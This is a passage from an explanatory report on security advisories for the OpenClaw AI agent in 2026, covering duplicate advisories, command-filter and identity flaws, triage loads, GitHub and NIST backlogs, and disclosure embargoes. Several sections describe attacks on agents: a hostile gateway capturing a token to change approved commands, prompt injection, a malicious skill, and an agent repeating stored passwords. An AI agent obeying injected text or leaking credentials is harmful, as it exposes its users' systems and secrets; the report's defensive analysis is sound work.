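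Some advisories were duplicated in a similar way. GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026) reproduces a notice of 31 March about a setup step that trusted unverified gateways, the servers through which OpenClaw's parts communicate. A second advisory for the same flaw appeared on 24 April, with a CVE from VulnCheck. GitLab's entry for it (2026), last updated on 6 May, marks it as a withdrawn duplicate. Until the withdrawal, anyone counting entries would have counted the flaw twice. A tracker run by the security company Corgea lists 100 advisories, including several such duplicates alongside the originals.

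Other publishers, such as Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), combine flaws in one notice. The revision history of BSI's *OpenClaw* (2026) shows that the office published a notice covering several OpenClaw vulnerabilities on 30 March and added CVE numbers over the following weeks. Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer, used OpenClaw to build a tracker that compares the project's page with GitHub's database and the CVE list every hour. He later added the fixed versions because readers were mistaking the number of advisories for the number of unpatched flaws.

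### One mistake, many advisories

Even without duplicates, the number of advisories would not equal the number of underlying mistakes. OpenClaw can restrict its agent to a list of approved commands, and Suwansathit and colleagues assign 77 advisories to the filter that enforces this list. The filter reads a command as text and infers which program will run. The shell that runs the command follows more complicated rules, so the two can interpret the same text differently.

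The researchers examined three such cases. The filter blocked a risky option of a sorting program only under its full name, so it let through the shortened names that the program also accepts. It did not recognise BusyBox, a single program that contains many others, so a user who approved one shell command run through BusyBox could unknowingly approve later ones too. It also misread certain line breaks, which could hide one command inside another. The maintainers fixed each flaw with a separate patch between 22 and 24 February. The researchers suggest running approved programs directly, without a shell, which would remove the need to predict what the shell will do.

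Many advisories also arose because OpenClaw identified people by names that others could take. The owner of an OpenClaw agent lists the people who may give it instructions. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, each person has a permanent account ID and a display name they can change, and OpenClaw accepted either. If the owner had allowed "alice", anybody who changed their display name to "alice" could instruct the agent. The Telegram connection had a similar flaw, because it accepted usernames, which one person can give up and another can claim. The automated tests for that connection checked that matching by username worked, because the developers had intended it as a convenience.

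OpenClaw connects to 15 messaging platforms, each with its own code for checking senders, and developers repeated the mistake of relying on changeable identities in several of these checks. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared check would have prevented 13 advisories. In their overview, they attribute all 119 advisories about messaging channels to changeable identities, but they examined only 35 of these closely. Of the 35, 13 involved the identity mistake, 10 concerned weak checks on whether a message really came from the platform, and 12 concerned leaked credentials or injected text. If those shares held for the rest, about 44 of the 119 would come from the identity mistake.

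### Whether patches left the cause in place

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw made trust decisions separately in each part of the program, so fixing one part could not stop attacks that used several. They describe three flaws that together could give an attacker full control of the user's computer. The attacker could make the agent connect to a hostile server, capture the access token it sent, and use the token to change which commands needed approval. The maintainers had to fix each flaw separately.

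The later counts are consistent with the patches having left the underlying causes in place. Between a February snapshot and mid-April, advisories about the command filter rose from 46 to 77, and those about messaging channels rose from 35 to 119. But more people were searching for flaws by then, and they may have found old ones that were still unpatched.

Zhang and colleagues offer a better test, though they designed it for another purpose. They wrote rules for two code-scanning programs using only advisories from before 1 April, then tried the rules on later advisories. With one program, the rules flagged 65.5% of the earlier advisories and 66.8% of the later ones. With the other, they flagged 79.0% and 75.1%. The similar rates indicate that the later flaws resembled the earlier ones.

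This measure is lenient because a rule counted as successful if it flagged anything in a file that the patch had changed. When the researchers ran the rules on OpenClaw's code of 5 June and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, only six were real problems. The resemblance also does not prove that earlier patches failed, since a flaw published in April may have been in the code since January. To find out, someone would have to trace when each faulty line was added to the code.

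Some repairs went beyond a single line or function. OpenClaw can run its agent in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. It originally did not check the container's settings, so a bad setting could give the agent access to the whole computer. The fix added 691 lines, including a new module that rejects dangerous settings. The maintainers also moved features out of the core program into plugins, which leaves less code that every user has to trust.

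### Whether credit rewards splitting

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* calls the project "a labor of love" with no bug bounty and no budget for one. In the finder's formula, *B* is therefore zero and the reward is only *R*, the value of credit. If one design mistake affects five messaging platforms, five advisories bring five credits for little more work than one, so a finder who cares about the number of credits has a reason to report the mistake separately for each platform.

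There is good evidence that people wanted credit they could count. Fort's post ranks finders by number of advisories, with his own company first and the GitHub user vincentkoc second. Vincent Koc, now chief architect of the foundation that runs OpenClaw, says in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) that he turned to security to get Steinberger's attention after Steinberger had ignored him. He also describes people who copied others' proposed code changes because a badge showed how many changes the project had accepted from each contributor.

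None of this shows that finders split their reports. An advisory in GitLab's database, about changing the list of permitted senders without administrator rights, comes closer to showing it. It has a section explaining why the report is not a duplicate, and describes one earlier advisory as "same authorization class, but different command path". A finder who wanted another credit would make that argument, but so would an honest one, because a second path may need its own repair. Separate advisories also help users, because someone who connects OpenClaw only to Telegram can ignore a flaw in the Nextcloud Talk connection.

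A direct test for splitting would compare the finder, cause and patch behind every advisory. If the same person often sent several reports that a single patch resolved, splitting would be a reasonable explanation. The public data allow only part of this test, because Zhang and colleagues could not find a code change that fixed the flaw for 130 of the 602 advisories. Those flaws may have been fixed, but outsiders cannot easily check the repairs, and a company that maintains its own modified copy of OpenClaw does not know which change to adopt.

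### What happened to 1,309 reports

OpenClaw received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, about 12 a day, according to its post. The maintainers had published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid, which left 28. At the OpenSSF's estimate of two to eight hours per report, triage alone would have required four to 16 full-time people. The real figure may be lower, since some reports took little effort to reject. Steinberger's examples include reports that the agent runs commands, which is its purpose, and that an attacker who already has the access token can misuse it.

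About 41% of the reports became advisories, a far higher share than curl confirmed in any period. The figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenClaw may publish an advisory for a minor weakness that curl would class as an ordinary bug. The closed reports were not necessarily all false, because the maintainers' triage instructions, reproduced in skills.sh's *Security Triage*, also allow them to close duplicates, reports outside the project's scope and flaws fixed before they reached a release. They may not close a report just because the development version contains a fix, since users of the latest release would still be at risk.

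Reports rated critical were less reliable than the rest. The maintainers published 14 of the 109 and closed 95, or 87%, while they closed 54% of the others. Finders had exaggerated severity on huntr too. The gap may look larger than it was, however, because the 109 exclude any real flaws that maintainers downgraded from critical to high.

At first Steinberger did much of this work. In March, according to MEXC's *OpenClaw founder criticizes GitHub vulnerability reporting as AI-generated reports flood the system* (2026), he complained on X that the reports were hard to share with a team because only administrators could see them, and that he spent hours sifting through machine-written ones. The security policy lists Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, as the person responsible for security and trust. Volunteers, most of whom had day jobs, helped with triage. Nvidia lent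 engineers, Tencent added full-time maintainers, and OpenAI, which Steinberger had joined in February, provided a tool that searches for flaws and proposes fixes.

The maintainers use AI to sort ordinary issues and proposed code changes but did not leave security decisions to it. According to the published summary of Steinberger's talk *State of the Claw* (2026), people still had to inspect reports carefully, even when an agent had evidently written them. Few reports came with a usable fix, and a hurried fix could break the product. In his post, Steinberger asks the security industry to give more credit to people who fix a flaw than to those who only report it.

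The policy also reduced the work by narrowing what counts as a vulnerability. It excludes prompt injection, exposing an installation to the public internet, sharing one gateway among people who do not trust one another, and attacks that require write access to the agent's memory files. According to OpenClaw's documentation (2026), the maintainers usually close a prompt injection report unless the attack also gets past a permission check, a login or the sandbox that confines the agent.

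OpenClaw assumes one trusted operator per gateway, so many of these exclusions make sense. If the owner lets a stranger instruct the agent, the stranger gets the agent's access, and no patch can prevent that without changing the product. The exclusion for memory files is harder to defend, because the agent may edit them on a stranger's instructions, as with the MCP configuration file.

People also used OpenClaw in ways the policy advises against. Fort cites a count of more than 42,000 installations reachable from the public internet. Steinberger objected to *Agents of Chaos*, a February study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He thought readers would take the results as typical, although the researchers had switched off protections and given the agents broad access. Such tests show what can happen in a badly configured installation but don't measure how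 many users have one.

Nobody outside the project can calculate a typical time to fix a flaw without the dates on which all the private reports arrived. Under OpenClaw's *Incident response*, critical and high-severity flaws get patched releases "as fast as practical" and others follow the normal release schedule, with no deadline in days. AISLE found, reported and helped to fix 15 flaws within a couple of weeks, but others it had reported were still waiting, so the finished cases alone make fixes look faster than they were.

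### Unsafe software or unusual openness

The severity ratings partly support reading OpenClaw's 602 advisories as proof that it was dangerous. Of the 446 advisories whose vulnerable code Zhang and colleagues could recover and scan, 146, about a third, were rated high or critical. The worst flaw that AISLE found, which would be serious even as a project's only advisory, let an anonymous caller reach the agent through its voice-call extension and use its tools without logging in.

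OpenClaw's defenders can argue that its maintainers published flaws that many vendors fix quietly. Two thirds of the same 446 advisories were of medium or low severity, and another project might have mentioned such fixes only in its release notes, or not at all. Steinberger says most of the fixes protect against threats that arise in shared installations and that most users never face. OpenClaw's fame also attracted people looking for vulnerabilities, as curl's did, and people find more vulnerabilities when they search harder.

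Both readings can be right. The individual flaws show that early versions of OpenClaw were unsafe for many of the ways people used them. But the number of advisories also depends on how many people looked for flaws and how readily the maintainers published them, so it cannot show that OpenClaw was less safe than a rival with ten advisories or none, especially if that rival is hosted.

The total is also a poor measure of progress. Steinberger wrote that incoming reports had dropped significantly as the team hardened the program, yet the project published advisories as quickly in early May as in early February. Some of the May advisories probably came from older reports. A user learns more from checking whether the installed version contains the latest fixes than from the total.

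### What advisories leave out

Users can also create risks through their own settings, which a new release won't fix. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* provides evidence of such problems from 162 Reddit posts, selected from more than 25,000, and 180 issues from OpenClaw's public tracker. Many concern ordinary access-control mistakes and unsafe execution, which advisories also cover, but the Reddit posts add accounts of how people had set up and used OpenClaw.

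One post describes an installation with a gateway open to others, no sandbox, passwords stored as plain text and too little logging. In another case, an agent asked to find a fault in a project might read a configuration file and repeat its passwords in the answer. Each action could be within the agent's permissions. No advisory could name a fixed version for this case, because the user has to move the passwords or restrict the agent's access.

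The researchers also collected 543 pieces of advice from the comments, such as giving the agent fewer permissions, isolating it from other programs and requiring a person's approval for risky actions. Most of these measures work without a patch. But the advice reaches only people who read the discussions, because neither a CVE scanner nor Dependabot would pass it on.

Malicious add-ons are another gap in the advisories. OpenClaw's users can install skills, which are packages of instructions and files that extend the agent, from a marketplace called ClawHub. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill that was presented as a source of financial data but came with instructions for users to install malware. Someone reported it as a public issue. The remedy was to remove the skill and warn the people who had installed it, because a new version of OpenClaw would not have cleaned their computers.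 Li and colleagues cite 1,184 malicious skills, but only 28 of the 470 advisories concern plugins or skills of any kind.

Filtering the marketplace creates a separate queue of moderation issues. OpenClaw's post reports that the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in one month. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills an automatic check had wrongly flagged as suspicious.

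The Reddit posts and issues are weaker evidence than advisories in one respect, because the researchers did not test whether attackers could exploit the problems. Of the 358 issues with a security label, the researchers dropped 178 that did not describe a concrete concern. Forty-three of the remaining 180 were still open when they collected the data, and anyone could read those reports, including attackers.

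## Spring to autumn 2026: advisories arrive faster than databases can check them

OpenClaw's maintainers and curl's security team each worked through their own queue, but once a project publishes a flaw, the record joins queues that all projects share. Two of these shared queues became overloaded in 2026. One is at GitHub, where staff review advisories so that Dependabot can send alerts, and GitHub let the waits grow. The other is at NIST, where analysts enrich CVEs so that corporate scanners can match them with installed software. NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE.

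### GitHub's figures for spring 2026

GitHub released figures after May 2026, when it published more reviewed advisories than in any month before.

| | Before the surge | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private reports per week | About 550 (January) | More than 3,000 (most of May) |
| Repository advisories per week | About 650 | More than 5,000 |
| CVE requests to GitHub per month | About 400 (a year earlier) | Almost 4,000 (May) |
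| Reviewed advisories per month | About 270 (two years earlier) | 1,560 (May) |

Reviewers produced more than five times their usual monthly output and still fell behind. GitHub had regularly missed its own publication targets since mid-April. Reviews took about a week at first, but later took several weeks for a significant share of advisories.

The weekly count of repository advisories overstates how many GitHub needs to review in full, because its staff do this only for advisories that affect a package in a supported registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. According to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, a curator has already looked at most advisories marked "unreviewed" and found no such package. Of the 2,903 CVEs that GitHub published in 2025, 1,480 concerned software outside these registries. Users of an agent distributed through a website instead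 of a registry may never get a Dependabot alert, even when the review queue is short.

Ruling an advisory out takes time too. From March to May, GitHub's staff made more than 6,000 decisions a month, including updates to old advisories. A rate of 5,000 repository advisories a week would bring in about 22,000 a month, and the staff also have to handle records from the NVD.

The work also became harder. A project may publish the same library in two registries, and a curator has to check each one separately. Sometimes the CVE record, the maintainer's advisory and the code history disagree about which versions are affected. In an invented example, an easy advisory takes three minutes and a hard one takes an hour. If the share of hard advisories rises from a fifth to two fifths, the average time rises from about 14 minutes to about 26, and the same staff can review only a little over half as many.

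The growth came from many projects. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories for 2026 by 23 September, up from at most 3,693 in each of the previous three full years. OpenClaw accounted for only 6% of the 2026 total. These figures do not separate agent software from other software, so the total share from agent projects is unknown.

### How long advisories waited for review

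The same study measured the review lag for repository advisories.

| Month in 2026 | Median review lag |
|---|---|
| January | 0.4 days |
| May | 5.7 days |
| July | 29.3 days |
| September (to the 23rd) | 41.4 days |

The months appear to refer to when GitHub published the reviewed advisory in its database. The data end on 23 September, so an advisory first published by a project in September could have waited at most about three weeks. A typical repository advisory that GitHub reviewed in September had therefore been public on the project's own page since about the start of August. During that time, attackers could read it there, but companies that relied on Dependabot got no alert.

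Segal and colleagues found that GitHub reviewed advisories roughly in the order in which projects had published them, including those whose fixes credited a coding agent. Its review rate can therefore be estimated from the growth in the lag between publication and review. Between mid-May and mid-July, the lag grew by about 24 days in 61. GitHub had therefore reviewed only about 37 days' worth of advisories in that time, which is about 60% of the rate at which projects had published them. From mid-July to mid-September, the lag grew by another 12 days in about 58, so GitHub was still falling behind, but its review rate had risen to nearly 80%. These estimates are rough, because they rest on monthly medians and the staff often reviewed several weeks' advisories in one burst.

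The table covers only finished reviews, so the waits it shows are shorter than those new advisories are likely to face. Reviewing advisories at 80% of the rate they arrive, GitHub would need about 52 days to review 41 days' worth. If it still reviewed 50 a day in September, as it did in May, about 2,600 advisories were waiting.

Reviewers can shorten the wait for critical flaws by taking them first. About 11% of the advisories in the study's comparison group, most of them from 2026, were critical. At that rate, 63 arrivals a day would include about seven critical advisories, which a team that reviews 50 a day could finish the same day. The other advisories would then wait roughly a week longer.

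GitHub says it prioritizes critical issues and considers a project's impact. It may have reviewed a few urgent advisories early without changing the overall order that Segal and colleagues found. But a reviewer who sorts by severity has to trust a rating that nobody at GitHub has checked yet. Finders have exaggerated severity on huntr and in their reports to OpenClaw, and the prospect of a faster review would give both finders and maintainers another reason to exaggerate it.

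GitHub refuses to clear the queue by publishing advisories unchecked, because wrong package names and version ranges would cause many false alerts. A programmer who gets several false alerts may ignore the next one. GitHub has instead given its curators AI tools for research, but people still make every decision.

### A model of the queue

Before the surge, Segal and colleagues had built a mathematical model of GitHub's reviews from advisories up to August 2025. It gives the average time *T*, in days, from the release of a patch to GitHub's review:

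*T* = 1/(*μ*₁ − *λ*) + *p*/*μ*₂

Here *λ* is the number of advisories that arrive per day and *μ*₁ is the number that GitHub can review per day. A share *p* of the advisories appear in the NVD first, which delays their entry into GitHub's review queue by 1/*μ*₂ days on average. Repository advisories go straight to the queue. In the model, any number of advisories can be in the NVD stage at once, but all advisories then wait in a single queue for review.

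The researchers set *λ* = 3.413, *μ*₁ = 3.433, *p* = 0.474 and *μ*₂ = 0.006. The first term is 1/0.020, or 50 days, and the second is 0.474/0.006, or 79 days. Their sum is about 129 days.

The first term depends on the spare capacity, *μ*₁ − *λ*. Advisories arrive at random, so several sometimes come at once. Reviewers with plenty of spare time soon catch up, but with almost none they are still working on one cluster when the next arrives. In the fitted model, reviewers are busy 99.4% of the time, and tiny changes have large effects:

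| Arrivals per day (*λ*) | Increase | Spare capacity per day | Average wait in the review queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.413 | None | 0.020 | 50 days |
| 3.423 | 0.3% | 0.010 | 100 days |
| 3.428 | 0.4% | 0.005 | 200 days |
| 3.433 or more | 0.6% or more | None | Grows without limit |

An increase of 0.3%, or one extra advisory every 100 days, would double the wait. When advisories arrive faster than *μ*₁, the formula no longer applies because the queue has no stable average. The wait then depends on how large the overload is and how long it has lasted.

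Segal and colleagues used the model to estimate the effect of more projects publishing repository advisories. Lowering *p* from 0.474 to 0.10 cuts the average time from 129 to 66.7 days. Projects did move in that direction. In their later study, about 80% of the advisories in the comparison group, again mostly from 2026, came from repository advisories, compared with 44% between July 2022 and August 2025. But this change reduces only the delay from going through the NVD. It doesn't add reviewers, and the typical wait for review still rose.

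### Why the fitted numbers mislead

The researchers chose the two review rates to match average times of 49.79 days for advisories that did not go through the NVD first and 211.63 days for those that did. A few very long waits can pull an average far above the typical wait. For a single queue, the model also predicts how the waits spread around the average, so we can compare its predictions with the times that Segal and colleagues observed for repository advisories after June 2022. Those advisories make up most of the group with the 49.79-day average.

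| Time from patch to review | Predicted from a 49.79-day average | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of advisories took no longer than | 14 days | 0.5 days |
| Half took no longer than | 35 days | 2 days |
| Three quarters took no longer than | 69 days | 12 days |
| 90% took no longer than | 115 days | 79 days |
| 99% took no longer than | 229 days | 582 days |

The observed median was two days, about a seventeenth of the prediction, while the slowest 1% took far longer than they would in a steadily busy queue. A likely reason is that the model measures waiting time from the date of the patch. If a maintainer fixes a flaw in 2022 and nobody writes an advisory until 2024, the model counts those two years as time in GitHub's queue, even though GitHub had not yet received the advisory.

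The median review took 0.45 days from the advisory's publication. A queue of the same kind with that median would have an average wait of about 0.65 days and spare capacity of 1.5 advisories a day. A 0.3% increase in arrivals would then lengthen the average wait by six minutes instead of 50 days. GitHub therefore probably had spare capacity in 2025, and it took a several-fold rise in arrivals to overload it.

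The arrival rate is also incomplete, because the researchers could find patch dates for only some advisories and *λ* covers only part of those. GitHub reviewed about 11 advisories a day in 2025 and 50 a day in May 2026, so 3.433 does not describe its staff's capacity. The model treats capacity as fixed, but GitHub increased it during the surge.

The evidence for the model is uneven. To test whether GitHub reviewed advisories first come, first served, the researchers looked for the largest set it had reviewed in the order the patches came out. This set contained 984 of 4,404 advisories, whereas a random order would give about 130. This supports a tendency to review advisories in order, with many exceptions.

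A second check is weaker. The researchers compared each advisory's place in the order of patches with its place in the order of reviews, and a t-test found no difference between the real and simulated data (p = 1.0). If these differences in place are signed, they always add up to zero, because every advisory that moves forward pushes others back, so a t-test, which compares averages, would return 1.0 for any model. The researchers say that other tests agreed but do not give the results. In any case, testing the order reveals little about the number of days.

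Comparing 2026 with earlier years by mean lag is also misleading, because the mean fell even though the typical review became slower. In the later study, the mean lag for repository advisories fell from 23.8 days in the historical group to 19.7 in the comparison group, but the median rose from 0.45 to 6 days, and the share that GitHub reviewed within a day fell from 70% to 21%.

The general lesson of the formula is still that when a queue has little spare capacity, a small rise in arrivals can make waits much longer. Once arrivals exceed capacity, the wait keeps growing until arrivals fall or capacity rises. Even then, the backlog would take a long time to clear. If 2,600 advisories are waiting, 50 more arrive each day and GitHub reviews 60 a day, clearing the backlog takes 260 days.

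### What a steady CVE assignment rate measures

While its queue grew, GitHub continued to assign a CVE to between 91% and 94% of the requests it received. It concludes that the requests have not clearly worsened. This rate cannot show whether most incoming vulnerability reports are valid.

Maintainers request a CVE from a repository advisory, normally after they have judged the report themselves. Most of the invalid reports never reach GitHub's CVE team, because a maintainer has already closed them. An invented example shows how little the rate depends on the original reports:

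| | Quiet month | Flooded month |
|---|---|---|
| Private reports | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reports that maintainers close as invalid | 60 | 960 |
| CVE requests | 40 | 40 |
| CVEs that GitHub assigns | 37 | 37 |
| Assignment rate | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Share of reports that were valid | 40% | 4% |

In the month flooded with reports, maintainers do ten times as much triage for the same result, but the assignment rate does not change. OpenClaw's maintainers closed more than half of their reports as invalid, and GitHub's percentage would not include any of that work.

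The steady rate suggests that maintainers kept triaging reports effectively. If they had started to pass on reports without checking them, GitHub would probably have rejected more requests. The rate doesn't measure how many hours they spent on triage.

A CVE does not prove that a flaw exists. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog found that 54 of 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository described flaws that AI had invented. These 54 had still reached the NVD. GitHub may not have assigned the identifiers, since many other authorities can. Each false entry can take up a security team's time, because someone has to check whether the company is affected.

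### NIST stops trying to enrich every CVE

CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but finders and vendors published 48,171 that year, so the backlog still grew.

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, explained at a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). He also said that new discovery tools based on language models had increased the number of product names his team had to handle. Scanners can match a product only after it has a standard name, so NIST has more work whenever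 someone finds a flaw in a program that the database has never listed.

NIST now prioritises flaws that are under attack or that affect either software used by the federal government or critical software, as defined in a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. It aims to enrich a flaw within one business day after it is added to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US government's list of flaws that attackers already use.

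NIST labels other CVEs "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to ask for one to be enriched, and NIST will do so as resources allow. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the authority that assigned the CVE has already supplied one. It reanalyses a changed record only if the change matters to the enrichment.

NIST also moved all unenriched CVEs that had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled", though it may return to some of them later under the new criteria. As a result, a flaw in a project like OpenClaw that got its CVE promptly in February could be taken out of the enrichment queue, while one that VulnCheck added on 5 March still had a chance of routine enrichment.

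The number of CVEs listed as "Not Scheduled" on NIST's public dashboard then fell from 123,755 on 15 April to 46,788 on 7 May, mostly in sudden drops of almost 20,000. Jericho, a blogger familiar with the work of the commercial database VulnDB, recorded these figures in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (2026) and asked where the missing CVEs had gone. NIST probably relabelled them. Its announcement said that staff would move a large group of older records to the category "Modified After Enrichment" in batches over two weeks, which fits the figures. The decline is therefore not evidence that analysts enriched 77,000 CVEs in three weeks.

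The backlog began in early 2024, before the surge in machine-assisted reports, when NIST had trouble with a contract renewal and with staffing. Just Security's *NIST Can’t Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* (2026) reports that the NVD has 21 analysts. At the 2025 rate, each would have enriched about 2,000 CVEs a year, or eight every working day.

### Which agent packages would qualify

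An agent flaw that attackers already exploit qualifies for priority if it is added to the government's catalogue. Someone must first notice the attack and trace it to that flaw, which is difficult on a badly logged installation like the one described on Reddit, and priority comes too late to help the first victims. Flaws in software the federal government uses also qualify, but according to Jericho, NIST has not released an exact list of the products this covers.

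This leaves critical software. NIST lists four attributes, and a component needs only one of them:

- it is meant to run with special privileges
- it can use a network or a computer's resources directly, or with privileged access
- it governs who may reach data, or systems that run physical equipment such as industrial machinery
- it does something that trust depends on, or has privileged access while working outside the usual trust boundaries

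The table applies this wording to the kinds of agent software described in earlier sections. The results are an interpretation of the definition, and NIST may decide differently.

| Software | What it can do | Fits the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Run commands, read files and control a browser | Yes |
| Coding assistants such as Cursor and Windsurf | Run commands and change files on a programmer's computer | Yes |
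| Framework component that runs code written by a model | Use the computer's resources directly | Yes |
| Tool server that runs commands | Use the computer's resources directly | Yes |
| Tool server that only looks up public information | Make network requests | Arguable |
| Library that only formats text for a model | Nothing beyond the program that calls it | Probably not |

The definition also refers to direct dependencies, so a product built on one of these frameworks may count even if its own code does little. Whether a hosted assistant counts matters less, because its customers have no installed version for a scanner to match.

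By this reading, most agent software that can do serious harm would qualify, but so would much other software, since almost any program that opens a network connection has some access to networking resources. Yet NIST left more than a third of new CVEs unscheduled in the first two months, so it must apply the definition more narrowly than it is written. A little-known tool server with a few hundred users could easily be excluded, as in the invented case at the start, even though it runs commands on a company's computer.

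A maintainer can check the status of each CVE and email NIST if it is marked "Not Scheduled". For a volunteer, this is one more task after the fix, the release and the advisory. Companies that need the product list have a better reason to ask, but they may not learn of the flaw until a scanner finds it, and the scanner may need the product list to find it.

### The first six months of the new policy

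The most detailed early count is *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026), which followed the CVEs published between 15 April and 15 June 2026. It comes from a company that sells enrichment data and so benefits if NIST's coverage looks poor.

| | CVEs | Share of all published |
|---|---|---|
| Published in the period | 13,441 | 100% |
| NIST gave priority | At most 8,342 | 62% |
| NIST did not schedule | 5,099 | 38% |
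| NIST completed an analysis | 6,759 | 50% |
| NIST added a product list | 6,755 | 50% |
| NIST added its own severity score | 2,645 | 20% |

Half of the new CVEs therefore had no NIST analysis by the end of the period. NIST had chosen not to analyze most of these, but 1,583 were priority cases that its analysts had not yet reached.

For the CVEs that NIST did analyse, the median time fell from 10.6 days in January to 3.7 in March, rose to 5.9 in April, then fell to 3.8 in May and 1.9 in June. Most of the improvement came before the new policy, so the policy cannot explain it. The June figure is too low because, as Bos points out, the medians exclude unfinished cases, and in a recent month the finished cases are mostly the quick ones.

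In the queueing formula, NIST reduced *λ*, the number of CVEs that join its queue, while GitHub tried to raise *μ*₁, the number it can review, without reducing *λ*. NIST may provide data within days for agent software on its priority list, but companies whose software is not on the list may wait indefinitely. GitHub eventually reviews nearly all advisories for packages that qualify, but by September a typical review took six weeks.

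Later evidence suggests that some priority CVEs waited too. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) examined CVEs of companies in Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence programme that uses frontier AI models. Of the CVEs published after the programme expanded in June, NIST had enriched 71% with a product list in the NVD by 10 September and 93% by 28 October. None of these counts covers agent software separately. A researcher could fill this gap by recording when, if ever, NIST enriched each CVE from a few dozen agent projects.

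The loss of NIST's severity scores may do less harm than the loss of product lists. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared NIST's scores with those of the authorities that assign CVEs. Each score combines several judgements, such as how complex an attack is. In data up to January 2025, 48% of the authorities typically differed from NIST on at least one judgement. Between February 2025 and March 2026, only 27 of 174 (16%) did. The researchers suggest better descriptions may explain the change.

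Disagreements still matter in individual cases. For one 2019 flaw, the Linux companies SUSE and Red Hat rated the attack complexity as high, while NIST and Canonical, another Linux company, rated it as low. Prompt injection also leads to such disputes, as with the Cursor flaw that scored 4.4. If NIST no longer routinely checks such scores, the first rating, which often comes from the vendor, is more likely to stand.

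NIST no longer scores most new CVEs, and some users cannot switch to another score. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, requires providers to use NIST's score, according to Bos.

Booth defended the new policy as a way to spend limited time on the flaws that matter most. Just Security calls it a mistake driven by scarcity. Large companies can buy the missing data or produce it with their own staff and language models, but a rural hospital often can't, so the policy widens the gap between them. Just Security urges Congress to provide tens of millions of dollars more a year and several times as many analysts. If each analyst enriches 2,000 CVEs a year, enriching 100,000 would take 50 analysts instead of 21.

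Jericho draws the opposite conclusion about money. He estimates that NIST spent about $6 million on the NVD in 2019, which he says would pay for the whole VulnDB team for over a decade. If he is right, better methods would help more than a larger budget. The comparison is hard to judge from outside because a commercial database and a public one may not do the same work, but it is a reason to ask what each enrichment costs before paying for more.

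NIST hopes to automate more of the process. On 12 August it published 30 questions about how to modernise the NVD with AI and asked for answers by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Meanwhile, the number of CVEs exceeded every estimate from the spring. The highest forecast that Booth's audience would have known in April was 70,135 for the whole year, from Jerry Gamblin, who also built the OpenClaw tracker. By 18 November the count had already passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

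## April to December 2026: whether to keep reported flaws secret

An embargo protects users only while nobody outside it finds the same flaw. Until recently, it was reasonable to assume that nobody would during the 90 days that many finders allowed. In spring 2026, maintainers of several large open-source projects concluded that this assumption no longer held, because people using similar AI tools were reporting the same flaws to them within days of one another.

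On 28 April, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) to the public mailing list oss-security. He wrote that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model's help, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. Most people who replied work on ordinary open-source software, so their experience applies to agent software only by inference. Agent software has shown the same pattern on a small scale. For example, several people separately reported the same flaw in GitHub Copilot.

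### Two ways a secret gets out

Stanley first worried that secret flaws would leak through public chatbots, because finders and maintainers type in the details and operators may train later models on them. The next day Stanley passed on two replies from colleagues. Some business licences promise that one customer's data will not reach another, and new data took about six months to reach a public model. OpenStack keeps flaws secret for 90 days at most, so if both points are right, training data will seldom reveal a flaw during its embargo. However, Stanley did not trust every operator to behave this way.

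Two people may find the same flaw without any leak if they ask similar models to search the same code. A third colleague objected that public models are slow and expensive, and that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Tarreau (2026) thought price mattered less than persistence, since a determined attacker can run a small model several times and help it search further. Willy Tarreau created HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, and has long helped to maintain the Linux kernel. He now releases fixes at once and omits revealing details from the accompanying notes.

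A calculation shows why the rate of rediscovery matters so much. If other people find a given flaw at random, on average once every *m* days, the chance that at least one of them finds it within *T* days is 1 − e^(−*T*/*m*). The values of *m* below are invented.

| Average time until someone else finds it (*m*) | Found within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 1% | 3% | 9% |
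| 60 days | 11% | 39% | 78% |

Most people who independently find the same flaw will report it too. If one in ten is an attacker, the second row implies a 14% chance that an attacker finds it within 90 days, and a 5% chance within 30. A shorter embargo therefore looks safer, but only if the fix is ready when it ends. If it isn't, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker, when in this example probably none of them knew about it. The case for short deadlines depends on whether they speed up the fix or let users protect themselves without one.

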